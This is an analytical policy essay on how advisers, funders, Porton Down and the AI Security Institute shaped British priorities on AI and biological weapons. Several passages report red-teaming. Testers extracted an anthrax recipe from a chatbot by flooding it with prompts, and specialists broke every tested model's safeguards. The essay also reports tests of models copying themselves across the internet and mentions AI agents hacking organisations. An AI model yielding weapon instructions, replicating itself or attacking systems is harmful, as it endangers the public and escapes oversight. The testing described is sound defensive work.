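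The groups also shared funders. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype founder and early investor in DeepMind, co-founded CSER and set up the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which funded CSER and was CLTR's main funder. By June 2022 the fund had given CLTR more than $2.8 million. Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, supported several of the taskforce's partners and had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. In August 2024 it gave CLTR a $5.1 million grant, which it filed under both biosecurity and advanced AI (Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience — General Support* (2024)). That grant came too late to affect the summit, but the filing shows how closely the two subjects were linked in these circles.

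#### What the groups had already achieved

The network's influence on biosecurity is well documented and predates ChatGPT. In 2019 Nelson, O'Brien and colleagues, some of them from the Future of Humanity Institute, sent evidence to a parliamentary committee examining the government's preparedness for infectious diseases and biological weapons. After the government published its Biological Security Strategy in June 2023, Rose, Nelson and colleagues (2023), in *Response to the UK Government's refreshed Biological Security Strategy (BSS)*, listed the commitments that matched what they or their organisations had recommended. These included central leadership, an outside advisory board to check the government's work, and a Biosecurity Leadership Council to bring in experts from universities and industry. Rose, Nelson and colleagues had answered the government's call for evidence and then joined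 discussions with the Cabinet Office team.

A group may overstate its own success when it lists the recommendations a government adopted, and others had probably asked for central leadership too. Still, by April 2024 Rose and one of her co-authors, Piers Millett, were members of the new council, according to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024), so the government had evidently come to rely on them.

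The connection with AI was newer. In their response to the strategy, Rose and colleagues mentioned AI once, in brackets, as enabling new tools, and gave more attention to screening DNA orders. Rose told the Lords that her work had focused on deliberate misuse only over the previous year, and that most of it concerned either DNA screening or the overlap between AI and the life sciences. So CLTR's biosecurity team seems to have turned to AI around spring 2023, about the same time as the government.

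That June, Sandbrink (2023) clarified the worry in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* by distinguishing language models from specialised biological design tools. Language models could already give information that might have helped past weapons programmes succeed. He expected them mainly to make misuse easier for people with little expertise, while design tools would extend what experts could do.

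The specialists qualified their warnings. Rose told the Lords that studies by RAND and OpenAI had found AI to be of little help in planning an attack, and that she did not expect someone with undergraduate training in biology to be able to engineer a more dangerous virus. She did think that a chatbot might help people troubleshoot in the laboratory.

#### How the groups reached No 10

The best evidence of influence on AI policy concerns one paper, *Frontier AI Regulation*, about highly capable models that could endanger public safety. Researchers from CLTR and GovAI published it in July 2023 with academics and staff from DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. Its summary refers to "what we term 'frontier AI' models", as quoted in GovAI's *Jess Whittlestone*. CLTR presented the paper at No 10 to the prime minister's special advisers on AI and two senior DSIT officials, according to a CLTR memo that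 Politico saw. In September the government renamed its taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce and confined the summit to frontier AI.

Company staff had helped to write the paper, so the term "frontier AI" could also have reached ministers through the companies. Either way, the focus on frontier AI narrowed the summit's agenda.

But the government did not adopt the paper's most controversial idea, that it should license the most powerful models. The idea had support in Parliament. Lucy Powell, Labour's spokesperson on digital policy, had already proposed in June that the state should license AI developers much as it controls medicines and nuclear power, but Sunak preferred voluntary testing. The network had more success in getting the government to accept its definition of the problem than its proposed law.

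CLTR also arranged to lend Whittlestone to DSIT one day a week before the summit, when she was already informally advising several of its policy teams. Luke Kemp, a researcher affiliated with CSER, told Politico that there had been a push to move people from organisations concerned with existential risk into policy jobs. He had objected to such secondments because he thought nobody would trust these groups as objective scholars if they were so closely tied to the bodies they wanted to regulate.

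In June 2023 Clifford told an effective altruism conference in London that people who cared about AI safety should look for ways to join the government, because each side knew so little about the other. He also cautioned that hyping apocalyptic dangers was not usually a good way to persuade policymakers. Ministers already recognised the danger of biological weapons, so the subject suited that advice well, but no known statement by Clifford shows that he or anyone else chose it for that reason.

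### What the AI companies said

Some AI companies were warning about biological misuse in 2023. In March, OpenAI published a safety report on GPT-4, which concluded that the model alone would not be enough for someone to make a chemical or biological weapon, though it could give them information that was harder to find with a search engine. In July, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told a US Senate hearing that within two or three years AI might allow many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks.

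Amodei had met Sunak and his officials at Downing Street two months earlier, along with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind (Perrigo 2025, *Ground zero for AI safety*). Their joint statement did not mention biological weapons, so it does not show whether any of them raised the subject.

Less than a week later, scientists and technology executives published the statement on extinction that Sunak would quote in October. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) described policymakers as panicked when Sunak announced the summit soon afterwards. The Center for AI Safety, the American non-profit that organised the statement, became one of the taskforce's partners in September. But the signatories mentioned pandemics only as a comparison to show how serious the danger was, and did not claim that AI would cause one.

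After that the companies had regular contact with officials, because the taskforce needed access to their models. Public records therefore show that company leaders persuaded ministers to take advanced AI seriously, or at least reinforced a view ministers already held. They do not show that a company brought the biological danger to Sunak's attention. Officials could easily have read the GPT-4 report or heard Amodei's testimony without a private briefing, so the companies may have influenced them without leaving much public record of it.

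AI companies have commercial reasons both to warn about their products and to stay quiet. A company that says its product may soon help terrorists invites regulation, but it also advertises the product's power and can present its safety work as a reason for governments to trust it more than its competitors. Clifford told MPs that OpenAI had been able to spend six months testing GPT-4 because it had no serious competitor at the time, and that it would face far more commercial pressure to release the next model quickly. If he was right, warnings from companies were no substitute for tests by someone else.

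### The charge of capture

Critics objected to both the ideas and the money behind them. The crudest objection to the ideas came from spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023), which claimed that followers of "cranky, esoteric fringe ideologies" with Silicon Valley money had captured Westminster. *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), from AlgorithmWatch, which also takes long-term dangers seriously, is calmer. It argues that effective altruism and longtermism, the view that we should give great weight to the distant future, have gaps when applied to AI's social and political effects, and receive outsized resources because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions.

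The second complaint was that AI companies had gained too much influence over the rules that might govern them. Andrea Miotti of Conjecture, an AI safety company in which Hogarth had invested, told Politico that people in the effective altruism movement had become "very subservient to the AI companies", and called this regulatory capture. His criticism is harder to dismiss because he shared the fear of advanced AI. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, argued that talk of frontier models gave large technology companies a reason to be included in the discussion, since only they were building such models. She also called the focus on existential risk a dangerous distraction from the harm that existing systems were doing.

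Gill noted just before the summit that critics also objected to its narrow list of participants. Jack Stilgoe, who helped lead the publicly funded Responsible AI programme, worried that a narrow range of interests would take over the taskforce's agenda.

A government spokesperson disputed that effective altruism had influenced its AI policy and said that Clifford was "not part of the core Effective Altruism movement". Officials said their consultation on regulation had drawn a broad range of views. Michael Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said that people inspired by effective altruism had been warning about AI before the current companies existed, and that many of the groups Open Philanthropy funded now supported strong regulation over the industry's objections. Whittlestone told Politico that she, too, was worried about companies dominating the debate and had pressed for more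 independent experts at the summit. TIME described her as wary of the conflicts of interest that come with working for an AI company.

The taskforce's work was broader than its critics had feared. In September it recruited Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang of the Collective Intelligence Project to develop tests of AI's social effects. In October it recruited Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's work on the ethics of machine learning. Its demonstrations at Bletchley covered harm to society as well as misuse and loss of control, and Clifford told MPs that he considered unacceptable bias a safety risk. These subjects later became lower priorities, but it was a Labour government that removed bias from AISI's remit in 2025, well after Clifford's job as summit representative had ended.

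Capture also does not easily explain the concern with biological weapons in particular. Aitken and Stilgoe were mainly criticising the attention given to superintelligent machines. A terrorist using a chatbot is a more ordinary danger, which police and intelligence agencies would have reason to take seriously whoever raised it. The evidence on regulation is mixed. Companies did not get licensing, which would have been the obvious rule to seek if they had wanted to keep smaller competitors out, but they also avoided any binding duty to let the government test their models.

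The network did not get everything it wanted on biology either. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience later urged AISI to assess the risks of specialised biological tools, arguing that work on frontier models had begun but narrow tools would need different measures. The Centre would hardly have needed to do this if the network had controlled the government.

Haydn Belfield, a CSER researcher who identifies as an effective altruist, gave Politico a different explanation for the change. Groups like his had been petitioning the government for years about pandemics, nuclear war and AI, and ministers were now more receptive. "I'm not sure we've gotten any better at it," he said. "I just think the world's gotten worse."

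Belfield had a reason to play down his colleagues' influence while journalists were accusing them of capture, but the 2019 evidence to Parliament supports his claim that they had been making similar arguments for years. If so, their persuasiveness cannot explain why ministers began to listen in 2023. Covid-19, ChatGPT and a prime minister who was interested in AI are better explanations. Belfield's account is weaker on access. In 2019 these groups were sending evidence to a committee. By the summer of 2023 CLTR was presenting a paper in Downing Street and advising DSIT, and an investor who shared many of the groups' fears was running the taskforce. When ministers wanted to know which dangers to worry about, the people around them included biological weapons in their answer.

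## The view that Dstl and Porton Down made the risk one the state could act on

Sunak's advisers in 2023 could warn him that AI might help someone make a weapon, but few could have judged whether a particular chatbot's answer would work. Britain employed people who could, many of them at the Ministry of Defence's laboratories at Porton Down, where scientists had been examining chemical and biological weapons for about a century. Ministers hear about many alarming possibilities and find it easier to act on those that somebody in government can examine.

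This is the strongest argument for the version of the readiness thesis in which a few specialists are enough if ministers listen to them.

### What Dstl does at Porton Down

The War Office set up an experimental station at Porton, near Salisbury, in 1916, after German troops used poison gas on the Western Front. Its scientists began working on biological weapons in 1940 and tested anthrax bombs on the Scottish island of Gruinard during the Second World War. Britain abandoned its chemical and biological weapons in the 1950s, and the work at Porton Down has been defensive since then. Dstl took over the site in 2001, when the government broke up its military research agency and turned most of the agency into QinetiQ, a company it later sold.

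Defensive work still involves the weapons themselves. Scientists cannot be sure that a detector, protective suit or antidote works until they have tested it against the real agent, and the treaties on chemical and biological weapons allow governments to keep small amounts for this purpose. Dstl also has laboratories at the highest containment level, for the most dangerous pathogens. UKHSA, the public health agency, has separate laboratories on the same site.

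People who do this work for years learn which stages of making or spreading an agent usually fail, and some see intelligence on what hostile states and terrorists have tried. AI specialists and most university biologists don't know these things. Dstl's hazard assessment team was already contributing to intelligence assessments before the Bletchley summit. Asking such a team whether a language model makes an attack easier extends the work it already does. According to the readiness thesis, this is how a government would take up a new risk.

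### Salisbury

On 4 March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia collapsed on a bench in Salisbury, a few miles from Porton Down. Eight days later Prime Minister Theresa May told the House of Commons that Dstl's scientists had identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the chemical weapons treaty, confirmed the identification in April. The Skripals survived, but the poison killed a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, according to Associated Press' *UK sanctions Russian labs and people over chemical weapons used on Navalny* (2026).

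Gary Aitkenhead, then Dstl's chief executive, told Sky News that his scientists had not established exactly where the nerve agent came from. May also relied on other evidence, including intelligence, when she blamed Russia. But her statement to Parliament depended on the laboratory result, which Britain got quickly from its own scientists. A country without such a laboratory would have had to ask an ally or wait for the OPCW.

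Ministers also learned from the attack what Porton Down was for. Ben Wallace was security minister in 2018 and later defence secretary, responsible for Dstl, until the end of August 2023. Jeremy Hunt was health secretary when the Skripals fell ill and chancellor when Sunak founded AISI. Either might have reminded colleagues that the state had weapons scientists who could work on AI, but this is a guess.

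It is unclear how much the poisoning of the Skripals in Salisbury affected biological security policy. The government published its first Biological Security Strategy less than five months later, in July 2018, but the strategy would probably have existed anyway. Novichok is a chemical agent, and the strategy also covered natural disease and laboratory accidents, which several departments had worked on for years. The effect on Porton Down is clearer, because eleven days after the poisoning the defence secretary, Gavin Williamson, announced £48 million for a new chemical weapons defence centre there.

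### The Navalny finding

Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, died in an Arctic prison in February 2024, and the Russian authorities said he had died of natural causes. Two years later Britain, Sweden, France, Germany and the Netherlands announced that tests on samples from his body had conclusively found epibatidine, a toxin found in South American frogs. They said in the *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (Government of Sweden, 2026) that poisoning was highly likely to be the cause of death and that the toxin does not occur naturally in Russia.

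They credited the tests to "national laboratories". The evidence for Dstl's part comes from a news report, V2 Radio's *Russia killed Alexei Navalny with dart frog poison, UK and allies say*, which said British scientists at Porton Down were understood to have played a key role. The evidence is stronger for Novichok, because the prime minister named the laboratory in Parliament.

Britain reported Navalny's poisoning to the OPCW as a breach of the chemical weapons treaty, according to the UK government's *UK confirms Russia poisoned Navalny in prison with rare toxin*. In July 2026 Britain sanctioned seven people and two Russian scientific institutes over their work on Novichok or epibatidine. The government dealt with epibatidine under the chemical treaty even though it comes from an animal. The case helps explain why Dstl and AISI both treat chemical and biological weapons as one subject.

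The finding came too late to influence anyone in 2023, but it suggests that Britain's small core of specialists had remained capable. It is weaker evidence about AI, because identifying the poison that killed someone is a different task from predicting whether a chatbot would help someone make one.

### The argument that only states can test

After the Bletchley summit, Matt Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that AI companies should not do all the testing themselves because they lacked "the knowledge of the most extreme cyber, bio and other threats" needed to test adequately for national security risks.

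He did not set out the reasoning in detail, but it is easy to reconstruct. To find out whether a model could help with a weapon, testers need questions that matter, and the most revealing concern the points where real weapons programmes got stuck. They also need the right answers. A company can check a model's ordinary biology against textbooks or hire a professor to mark it, but some of the answers about weapons exist only in classified files. A company that worked them out for itself would be creating the kind of document it wanted to keep from attackers.

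The questions need to stay secret as well. When an MP asked whether a model might learn from the government's tests, Clifford answered that Britain's agreements with the companies provided for "logging-free access", so no company would use the government's inputs in a later model. He also wanted officials to test each model in the form the public would get. If customers could retrain a model on their own data, for instance, the government should test it after retraining.

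The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a case that supports his point. In May 2026 four of AISI's experts were trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. It refused at first, but gave them a recipe after a program sent it thousands of questions and prompts. Getting past the refusal took skill with AI, but judging whether the recipe would have worked requires knowledge of anthrax, and the reporters did not say whether anyone had checked it.

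Clifford's argument is most convincing for the few questions that depend on secret knowledge. Many worries about chatbots are more ordinary, such as whether a beginner could complete a long series of laboratory tasks, which private researchers can study with harmless materials. Companies can also hire former government employees. Even the British government hired a private company, Gryphon Scientific, to help with its tests.

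The argument also applies to risks other than biology. Clifford mentioned cyber threats first, and GCHQ, which holds Britain's secret expertise in hacking, was much more closely connected to the taskforce than Porton Down was. GCHQ's director sat on the taskforce's advisory board. If secret expertise had decided the order of priorities, Sunak should have put hacking ahead of weapons in his Royal Society speech.

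### Dstl's recorded part in testing AI

The public record of Dstl's work on AI testing starts too late to confirm this explanation. None of the seven advisers the Frontier AI Taskforce named in September 2023 came from Dstl. But one of them was the government's chief scientific adviser for national security, who could easily have put the taskforce in touch with Porton Down. Such informal contact would leave little public trace, so its absence from the published reports is only weak evidence that it did not happen.

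Ministers announced a partnership with Dstl in February 2025, when they renamed the institute. Ten days later, Kyle wrote in a statement to Parliament that AISI "will partner" with Dstl, the Laboratory for AI Security Research and the national security community. The future tense suggests a new or expanded arrangement, although governments often announce existing work this way. He did not say what Dstl would do. He specifically promised to build on the expertise of only one body, the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ.

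In December 2025 the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* said that "defence science agencies" were working closely with AISI to monitor developments, address cyber threats and build resilience. These agencies presumably include Dstl, but the factsheet did not mention biology as a purpose of the work.

The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) job advertisements from 2026 are more informative. The successful candidate for *Technical Programme Manager, Chem-Bio*, which closed on 19 July, would manage the technical relationship with Dstl, UKHSA, the Ministry of Defence and others. The duties included arranging data sharing, carrying out joint technical work and working out what the team needed to use classified computers. These duties show that by mid-2026 the partnership existed in more than press releases, and that AISI expected it to grow.

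The AI Security Institute (AISI) advertisement *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* listed experience with Dstl as something strong candidates might have, alongside experience with universities, AI companies and biotechnology firms. The main requirements were skill with biological AI models and a grasp of computational biology. The scientist would also need Developed Vetting, the clearance for people who regularly see top secret material, which usually requires about ten years' residence in Britain. AISI's *Engineering Lead, Chem-Bio* reserved the post for British nationals and asked the engineer to extend the team's access to secure computers.

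Dstl and AISI are publicly known to work together, some of the work is classified, and AISI's staff need high security clearances to do it. The public cannot know how many Dstl scientists take part, whether they write questions or check the models' answers, or whether their findings have ever changed a company's plans. The New York Times reported that AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies.

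### What AISI's chemical and biological team has found

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 is the main public account of the team's results. It summarises two years of tests on more than 30 AI systems.

For some of the tests, the team wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one on chemistry and one on biology, and gave them to people with doctorates or similar experience. These experts scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. Models first beat the experts in biology in early 2024, and the best now score up to 60% higher. On questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong, the experts scored 44% and the best models scored almost 90% higher, which would put the models a little above 80%. By mid-2025 models were also beating experts at diagnosing problems from photographs.

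An exam of this kind tests only the model, so to measure uplift the team asked non-experts to write a laboratory plan for recovering a virus, giving some of them frontier models and others only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high in the group with AI (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* made the result sound stronger by describing non-experts with AI as almost five times more likely to write a feasible plan. The result was 4.7 times the odds, which are successes divided by failures, so 10 successes in 100 attempts give odds of 10 to 90. When success is common, a large increase in the odds can mean a much smaller increase in the success rate. The table shows what 4.7 times the odds would mean at different starting success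 rates.

| Success rate with the internet alone | Success rate with AI | Times as many successes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 4.0 |
| 10% | 34% | 3.4 |
| 30% | 67% | 2.2 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 |

AISI did not publish the success rates or the number of participants, so readers cannot tell which row is closest to the truth. Any of the rows would be a substantial gain, but a jump from 5% to 20% would mean that most people still failed with AI.

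The team marks plans written by AI models on a ten-point scale, on which any plan scoring below five lacks something essential. Other AI models do the marking, and the team tried out selected plans in a laboratory to check the scores. Transformer's article could leave readers thinking that the whole comparison between novices took place in a laboratory, but the novices produced written plans. AISI did not say which laboratory checked the scores or whether Dstl took part. Porton Down would be an obvious place for such work, but AISI withholds this sort of detail.

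AISI wrote only two sentences about practical work. Its internal studies had found that novices with access to a language model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. AISI gave no figures and no comparison with people who worked without AI. Heavier users may have done better because the model helped them, or because keen and able participants both asked more questions and did better work.

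The clearest progress was in safeguards. AISI's specialists broke through the protections of every system they tested, but some took much more effort than others. The time an expert needed to get answers to requests related to biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. Companies had defended biology better than most other subjects. AISI shares its findings with developers, so it may be responsible for some of this improvement, but the companies had also been adding their own protections.

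### Novices in a laboratory

The best public test of whether AI helps beginners with practical work came two months later, from outside government. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus. The virus does not cause disease. The companies' safety filters were switched off, so refusals should not have been the main obstacle.

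Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, so AI made no statistically significant difference to the main result. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing human cells, which 68.8% managed with AI and 55.3% without it, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Participants with AI also tended to get further through each task. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have had no effect or made success less likely.

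Hong and colleagues acknowledged that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, because so few people in either group finished the core tasks. They had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

The trial would have been much more likely to detect an effect as large as the one AISI found in written plans. If AI had multiplied the odds of success by 4.7 from the internet group's 6.6% success rate, the AI group would have had about 19 successes instead of four. The two results are consistent if AI helps beginners much more with planning than with doing the work. Later experiments with written and computer-based tasks have also found large gains for novices.

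Participants' ratings and behaviour suggest the same conclusion. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle equipment teaches more than reading about it. Over the weeks, people with AI came to think it less useful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Those who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, which seems to conflict with AISI's finding about heavier use.

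The trial may have understated the danger, because it used models from the summer of 2025, and both the models and people's skill at using them have improved since. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. But participants did not have to do some of the hardest parts of a real project, including setting up a laboratory and obtaining materials, so success in the trial would still have fallen far short of making a weapon.

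Evidence from other laboratories is sparse. Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory best known for nuclear weapons, ran a pilot in which staff with no laboratory experience tried a basic genetic engineering exercise, some with an AI model and some with only the internet. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes the pilot, which had no more than ten participants, too few to settle anything. The paper does show that a weapons laboratory can publish research of this kind without giving away secrets, and Dstl could presumably do the same.

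This evidence weakens the claim that only the state can test. Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, funded the most open and rigorous laboratory trial, which Hong and colleagues ran. The researchers consulted national security experts on the design and on whether publication was safe, but they did not need a government laboratory. The state's advantage is that it can study questions private researchers cannot safely ask, and almost nothing about AISI's work on those questions is public.

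### Did the expertise come too late?

By February 2025, when ministers announced the partnership with Dstl, biological weapons had been prominent in the government's talk about AI for well over a year. AISI had also been testing models on chemistry and biology for at least ten months, under research leaders who were not weapons specialists. If Porton Down had been the reason for the priority, we would expect its scientists to appear in the record near the start of the work, but they appear only after AISI had begun to build its own team.

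The government's intelligence-based paper of October 2023 adds to the doubt, because it put help with weapons last among its six risks. Somebody at Porton Down could easily have written that assessment, since people who know how hard these weapons are to make may be less alarmed by a chatbot than a technology investor is. If Dstl influenced the paper, it seems to have made the government's analysis less alarming than Sunak's speech.

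Defenders of this explanation can reply that Dstl's existence mattered in 2023, even if Dstl had not raised the alarm and nobody there had yet looked at a language model. Without Porton Down and the intelligence agencies, Sunak's claim that only governments could properly assess risks to national security would have been empty. Ministers already knew from Salisbury that the state had weapons scientists who could give them an answer within days, so they could promise to test for this danger without first creating a new field of expertise.

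The reply is plausible, and it fits what happened after Sunak lost office. Labour removed bias from AISI's remit but kept chemical and biological weapons, and brought in Dstl at the same time. A new government may find it harder to drop a risk that has a permanent body of experts behind it. But the data protection and equality regulators also deal with bias, and Labour still removed it. The security experts could help to sustain the security work only once ministers wanted it.

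Supporters of this view can also argue that Dstl scientists may have secretly briefed No 10 or the taskforce throughout 2023. That is possible, but if classification can explain any gap in the record, no evidence could count against the view. Some evidence could settle the matter without revealing anything about weapons, such as the date Dstl staff first joined the taskforce's work, or the minutes of a meeting held before the summit's aims came out in September 2023.

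## Where the explanations part, and what the evidence says

The four explanations agree on most of what happened in 2023. They differ on five points: what came first, what happened when the priority's champions left, why some dangers became higher priorities than others, how far action matched words, and how much Britain took from the United States. In the table, "fits" means that events went as the explanation predicts, and "against" means that they did not.

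| Point | Ready institutions | Sunak and Downing Street | Advisers, think tanks and companies | Dstl and Porton Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events | Partly: biodefence is old, but its work on AI appears late | Fits for AI safety; others raised biology first | Fits: they gave warnings before ministers did | Against: recorded work on AI starts in late 2024 |
| Departures | Fits, though the body that lasted was new | Against: the priority outlived Sunak | Partly: some left, others stayed inside AISI | Partly: its role grew under Labour |
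| Other dangers | Fits for cyberattacks; against for loss of control and nuclear weapons | Partly: covers loss of control, but not why biology led | Fits best | Against: biology overtook chemistry |
| Words and action | Fits within biology | Fits: testing without law | Partly: they got tests but not licensing | Fits for testing, though details are secret |
| Borrowing from the US | Against: Britain bought expertise and depends on access | Partly: Sunak led on the summit and institute | Fits: the network crossed the Atlantic | Against: its knowledge is little use without the models |

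### What came first

Britain had employed weapons scientists for about a century when ChatGPT appeared, so in one sense the expertise came first, but it matters more when those scientists began to work on AI. The earliest public link between Dstl and AISI dates from November 2024, three months before ministers announced a partnership between the two. The Cabinet Office's *UK and its allies must stay one step ahead* named both as partners in a new Laboratory for AI Security Research, which would start with about £8 million. But that laboratory was mainly for cyber defence, and by then ministers had been talking about AI and biological weapons for more than a year.

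The advisers' warnings came earlier, with Clifford's in June 2023. But the March white paper had already used biosecurity as an example, and no public record shows who put it there. Officials may therefore have been ready for the idea, although one example in a long paper is weak support.

The evidence came after the UK had set its priority. When the summit met, RAND researchers were still comparing what an attacker could learn from language models with what they could learn from a web search, according to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS. A week later, Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the risk from existing models was "relatively low".

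*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed four early studies of whether chatbots help people plan a biological attack. In one, students with no scientific training gathered worrying information from chatbots, but there was no comparison group using only the internet. RAND's study had one, and the teams with a language model did not produce significantly better plans. OpenAI tested 100 people, half of them with doctorates in biology, and also found no statistically significant gain. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" but didn't give enough detail for outsiders to judge whether it was significant. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the available evidence did not support popular concerns about AI and biological risk.

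Studies this small could easily have missed a moderate effect. Peppin and two co-authors worked for Cohere, which sells general-purpose language models, and the review's recommendation to focus on specialised biological models instead would suit the company. But the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which the US Congress created, took the same view of language models in January 2024. The British government had been similarly cautious in its intelligence-based paper three months before. AISI published strong evidence of uplift only in December 2025, more than two years after biosecurity appeared in the summit's aims.

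Ministers therefore acted on a forecast. That can be sensible, because waiting for proof that AI helps people make weapons may mean waiting until an attack. But the order of events is evidence against any account in which weapons scientists discovered the danger and reported it to ministers.

### What survived the departures

Clifford's last day as Sunak's summit representative was 10 November 2023. If the priority had depended on him, it should have faded over the next year, but he returned too soon for a fair test. After Labour won the 2024 election, it asked him to devise a new AI strategy, according to *The UK's AI Policy Pivot* (2024), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. He then advised Starmer, and by October 2026 he was leading international affairs at Anthropic, as Reid noted.

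Labour's removal of Nitarshan Rajkumar, who helped found AISI, is more useful evidence. He lost his post as a senior policy adviser within about two months of the party taking office. Labour also cancelled £1.3 billion of planned AI investment, including £800 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh, and scaled back its support for an AISI office in San Francisco. AEI asked whether Britain's leadership on AI safety had been brief. The question was reasonable at the time, but AISI kept its funding and continued testing. Mint's *AI oversight* reported that AISI got £240 million from the government in 2025, probably to cover several years.

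Labour also kept the focus on biological weapons. In the speech announcing AISI's new name, which DSIT published as *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle described the staff as scientists who would not decide what counted as bias. He then listed their work on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and human control of AI, in that order. Weapons research suited this description because few people would call it political.

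Starmer's departure in July 2026 is a cleaner test, because AI had little to do with it. WKYU's *Keir Starmer resigns, Andy Burnham becomes U.K. prime minister* (2026) attributes it to his poor approval ratings, his choice of Peter Mandelson as ambassador to Washington and Labour's losses in local elections. Burnham had shown little interest in AI, yet three months after he replaced Starmer, his chancellor announced £165 million for AI and biosecurity. But that summer AI agents had hacked several real organisations, which raised concern about AI's dangers in general. The Straits Times reported that Burnham told MPs it was "unbelievable" how quickly the issue had grown since he took office. Without those incidents he might have let the subject drop.

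Sunak's enthusiasm can explain how the priority started, but not why it survived two changes of prime minister and one change of governing party. Officials kept it going through AISI and the Biological Security Strategy, both of which his government created in 2023. The UK government was still reporting on the strategy in July 2026. This supports an explanation based on institutions, but not quite the one the readiness thesis offers, because the government built part of its readiness at the same time as it set the priority.

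### Four other dangers

If existing institutions decide which AI risks a government takes up, the same should be true of dangers other than biological weapons. In 2023 the British state gave different amounts of support to work on cyberattacks, loss of control, nuclear weapons and chemical weapons.

#### Cyberattacks

The UK had its strongest institutional base in cyber security, at GCHQ and its National Cyber Security Centre. Evidence about AI also accumulated faster in this area. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology reported in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that models' success on apprentice-level cyber tasks had risen from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. By 2026 cyber misuse came first in AISI's list of risks, and ministers were funding new defences, as the readiness thesis would predict.

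This explanation works less well for 2023, when Sunak put weapons ahead of cyberattacks. Diplomacy explains part of this. Sunak had invited China to the Bletchley summit, and CSIS noted that China was a major concern in Washington's debate about AI and hacking. Agreement on biological weapons looked easier because nearly every country at the summit had joined the treaty banning them.

#### Loss of control

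The UK government took up the risk of losing control of AI even though no British agency was responsible for it in 2023. This is the clearest evidence against the claim that a government will take up a risk only if an institution for it already exists.

The government then created the expertise it lacked. The AI Security Institute used accident-analysis methods from the nuclear and aviation industries to work out how control of an AI system might fail. Transformer reported that models' success rate on the institute's tests of copying themselves across the internet rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, although the institute thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

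Older agencies joined later. In October 2025, almost two years after Bletchley, Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, said the service needed to consider future risks from autonomous AI that might evade human control (quoted in The Independent's *MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI* (2025)). By autumn 2026 loss of control was Burnham's main concern about AI, and Darren Jones, who had signed the foreword to the July biosecurity report, was writing to the Prime Minister about the unsafe development of superintelligence.

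#### Nuclear weapons

Britain has a much larger establishment for nuclear weapons than for biological defence. The Atomic Weapons Establishment at Aldermaston designs and maintains the country's warheads and employs thousands of people, many with the kind of secret knowledge that Clifford thought testers needed. Yet none of AISI's six risk domains is nuclear. In its research agenda, AISI named Dstl and the National Cyber Security Centre as partners, but not Aldermaston.

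British policy on military AI covers nuclear weapons. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States pledged to keep humans in control of decisions to use them. But Britain has not publicly expressed concern that a chatbot might help somebody build one. AISI may test for this in secret, possibly with Aldermaston's help. It has published less about nuclear weapons than about biological ones, even though both subjects are highly sensitive.

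The likely reason is that a terrorist group would struggle to get enriched uranium or plutonium, even with excellent instructions. States control these materials closely, whereas the starting materials for a biological weapon are more widely available. AISI wrote that it chooses risks partly by how much the most advanced AI worsens them. Nuclear weapons would rank low on that criterion, however much nuclear expertise the state has.

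#### Chemical weapons

Porton Down's best-known recent success was identifying the Novichok used in Salisbury, a chemical weapon. If its scientists' expertise had set the priority, chemical weapons should have been at least as prominent as biological ones.

The evidence on this is mixed. Sunak and Kyle both mentioned chemical and biological weapons together, and AISI tests models on both. But when the government chose only one, as in the summit's aims and the new 2026 laboratory, it chose biology.

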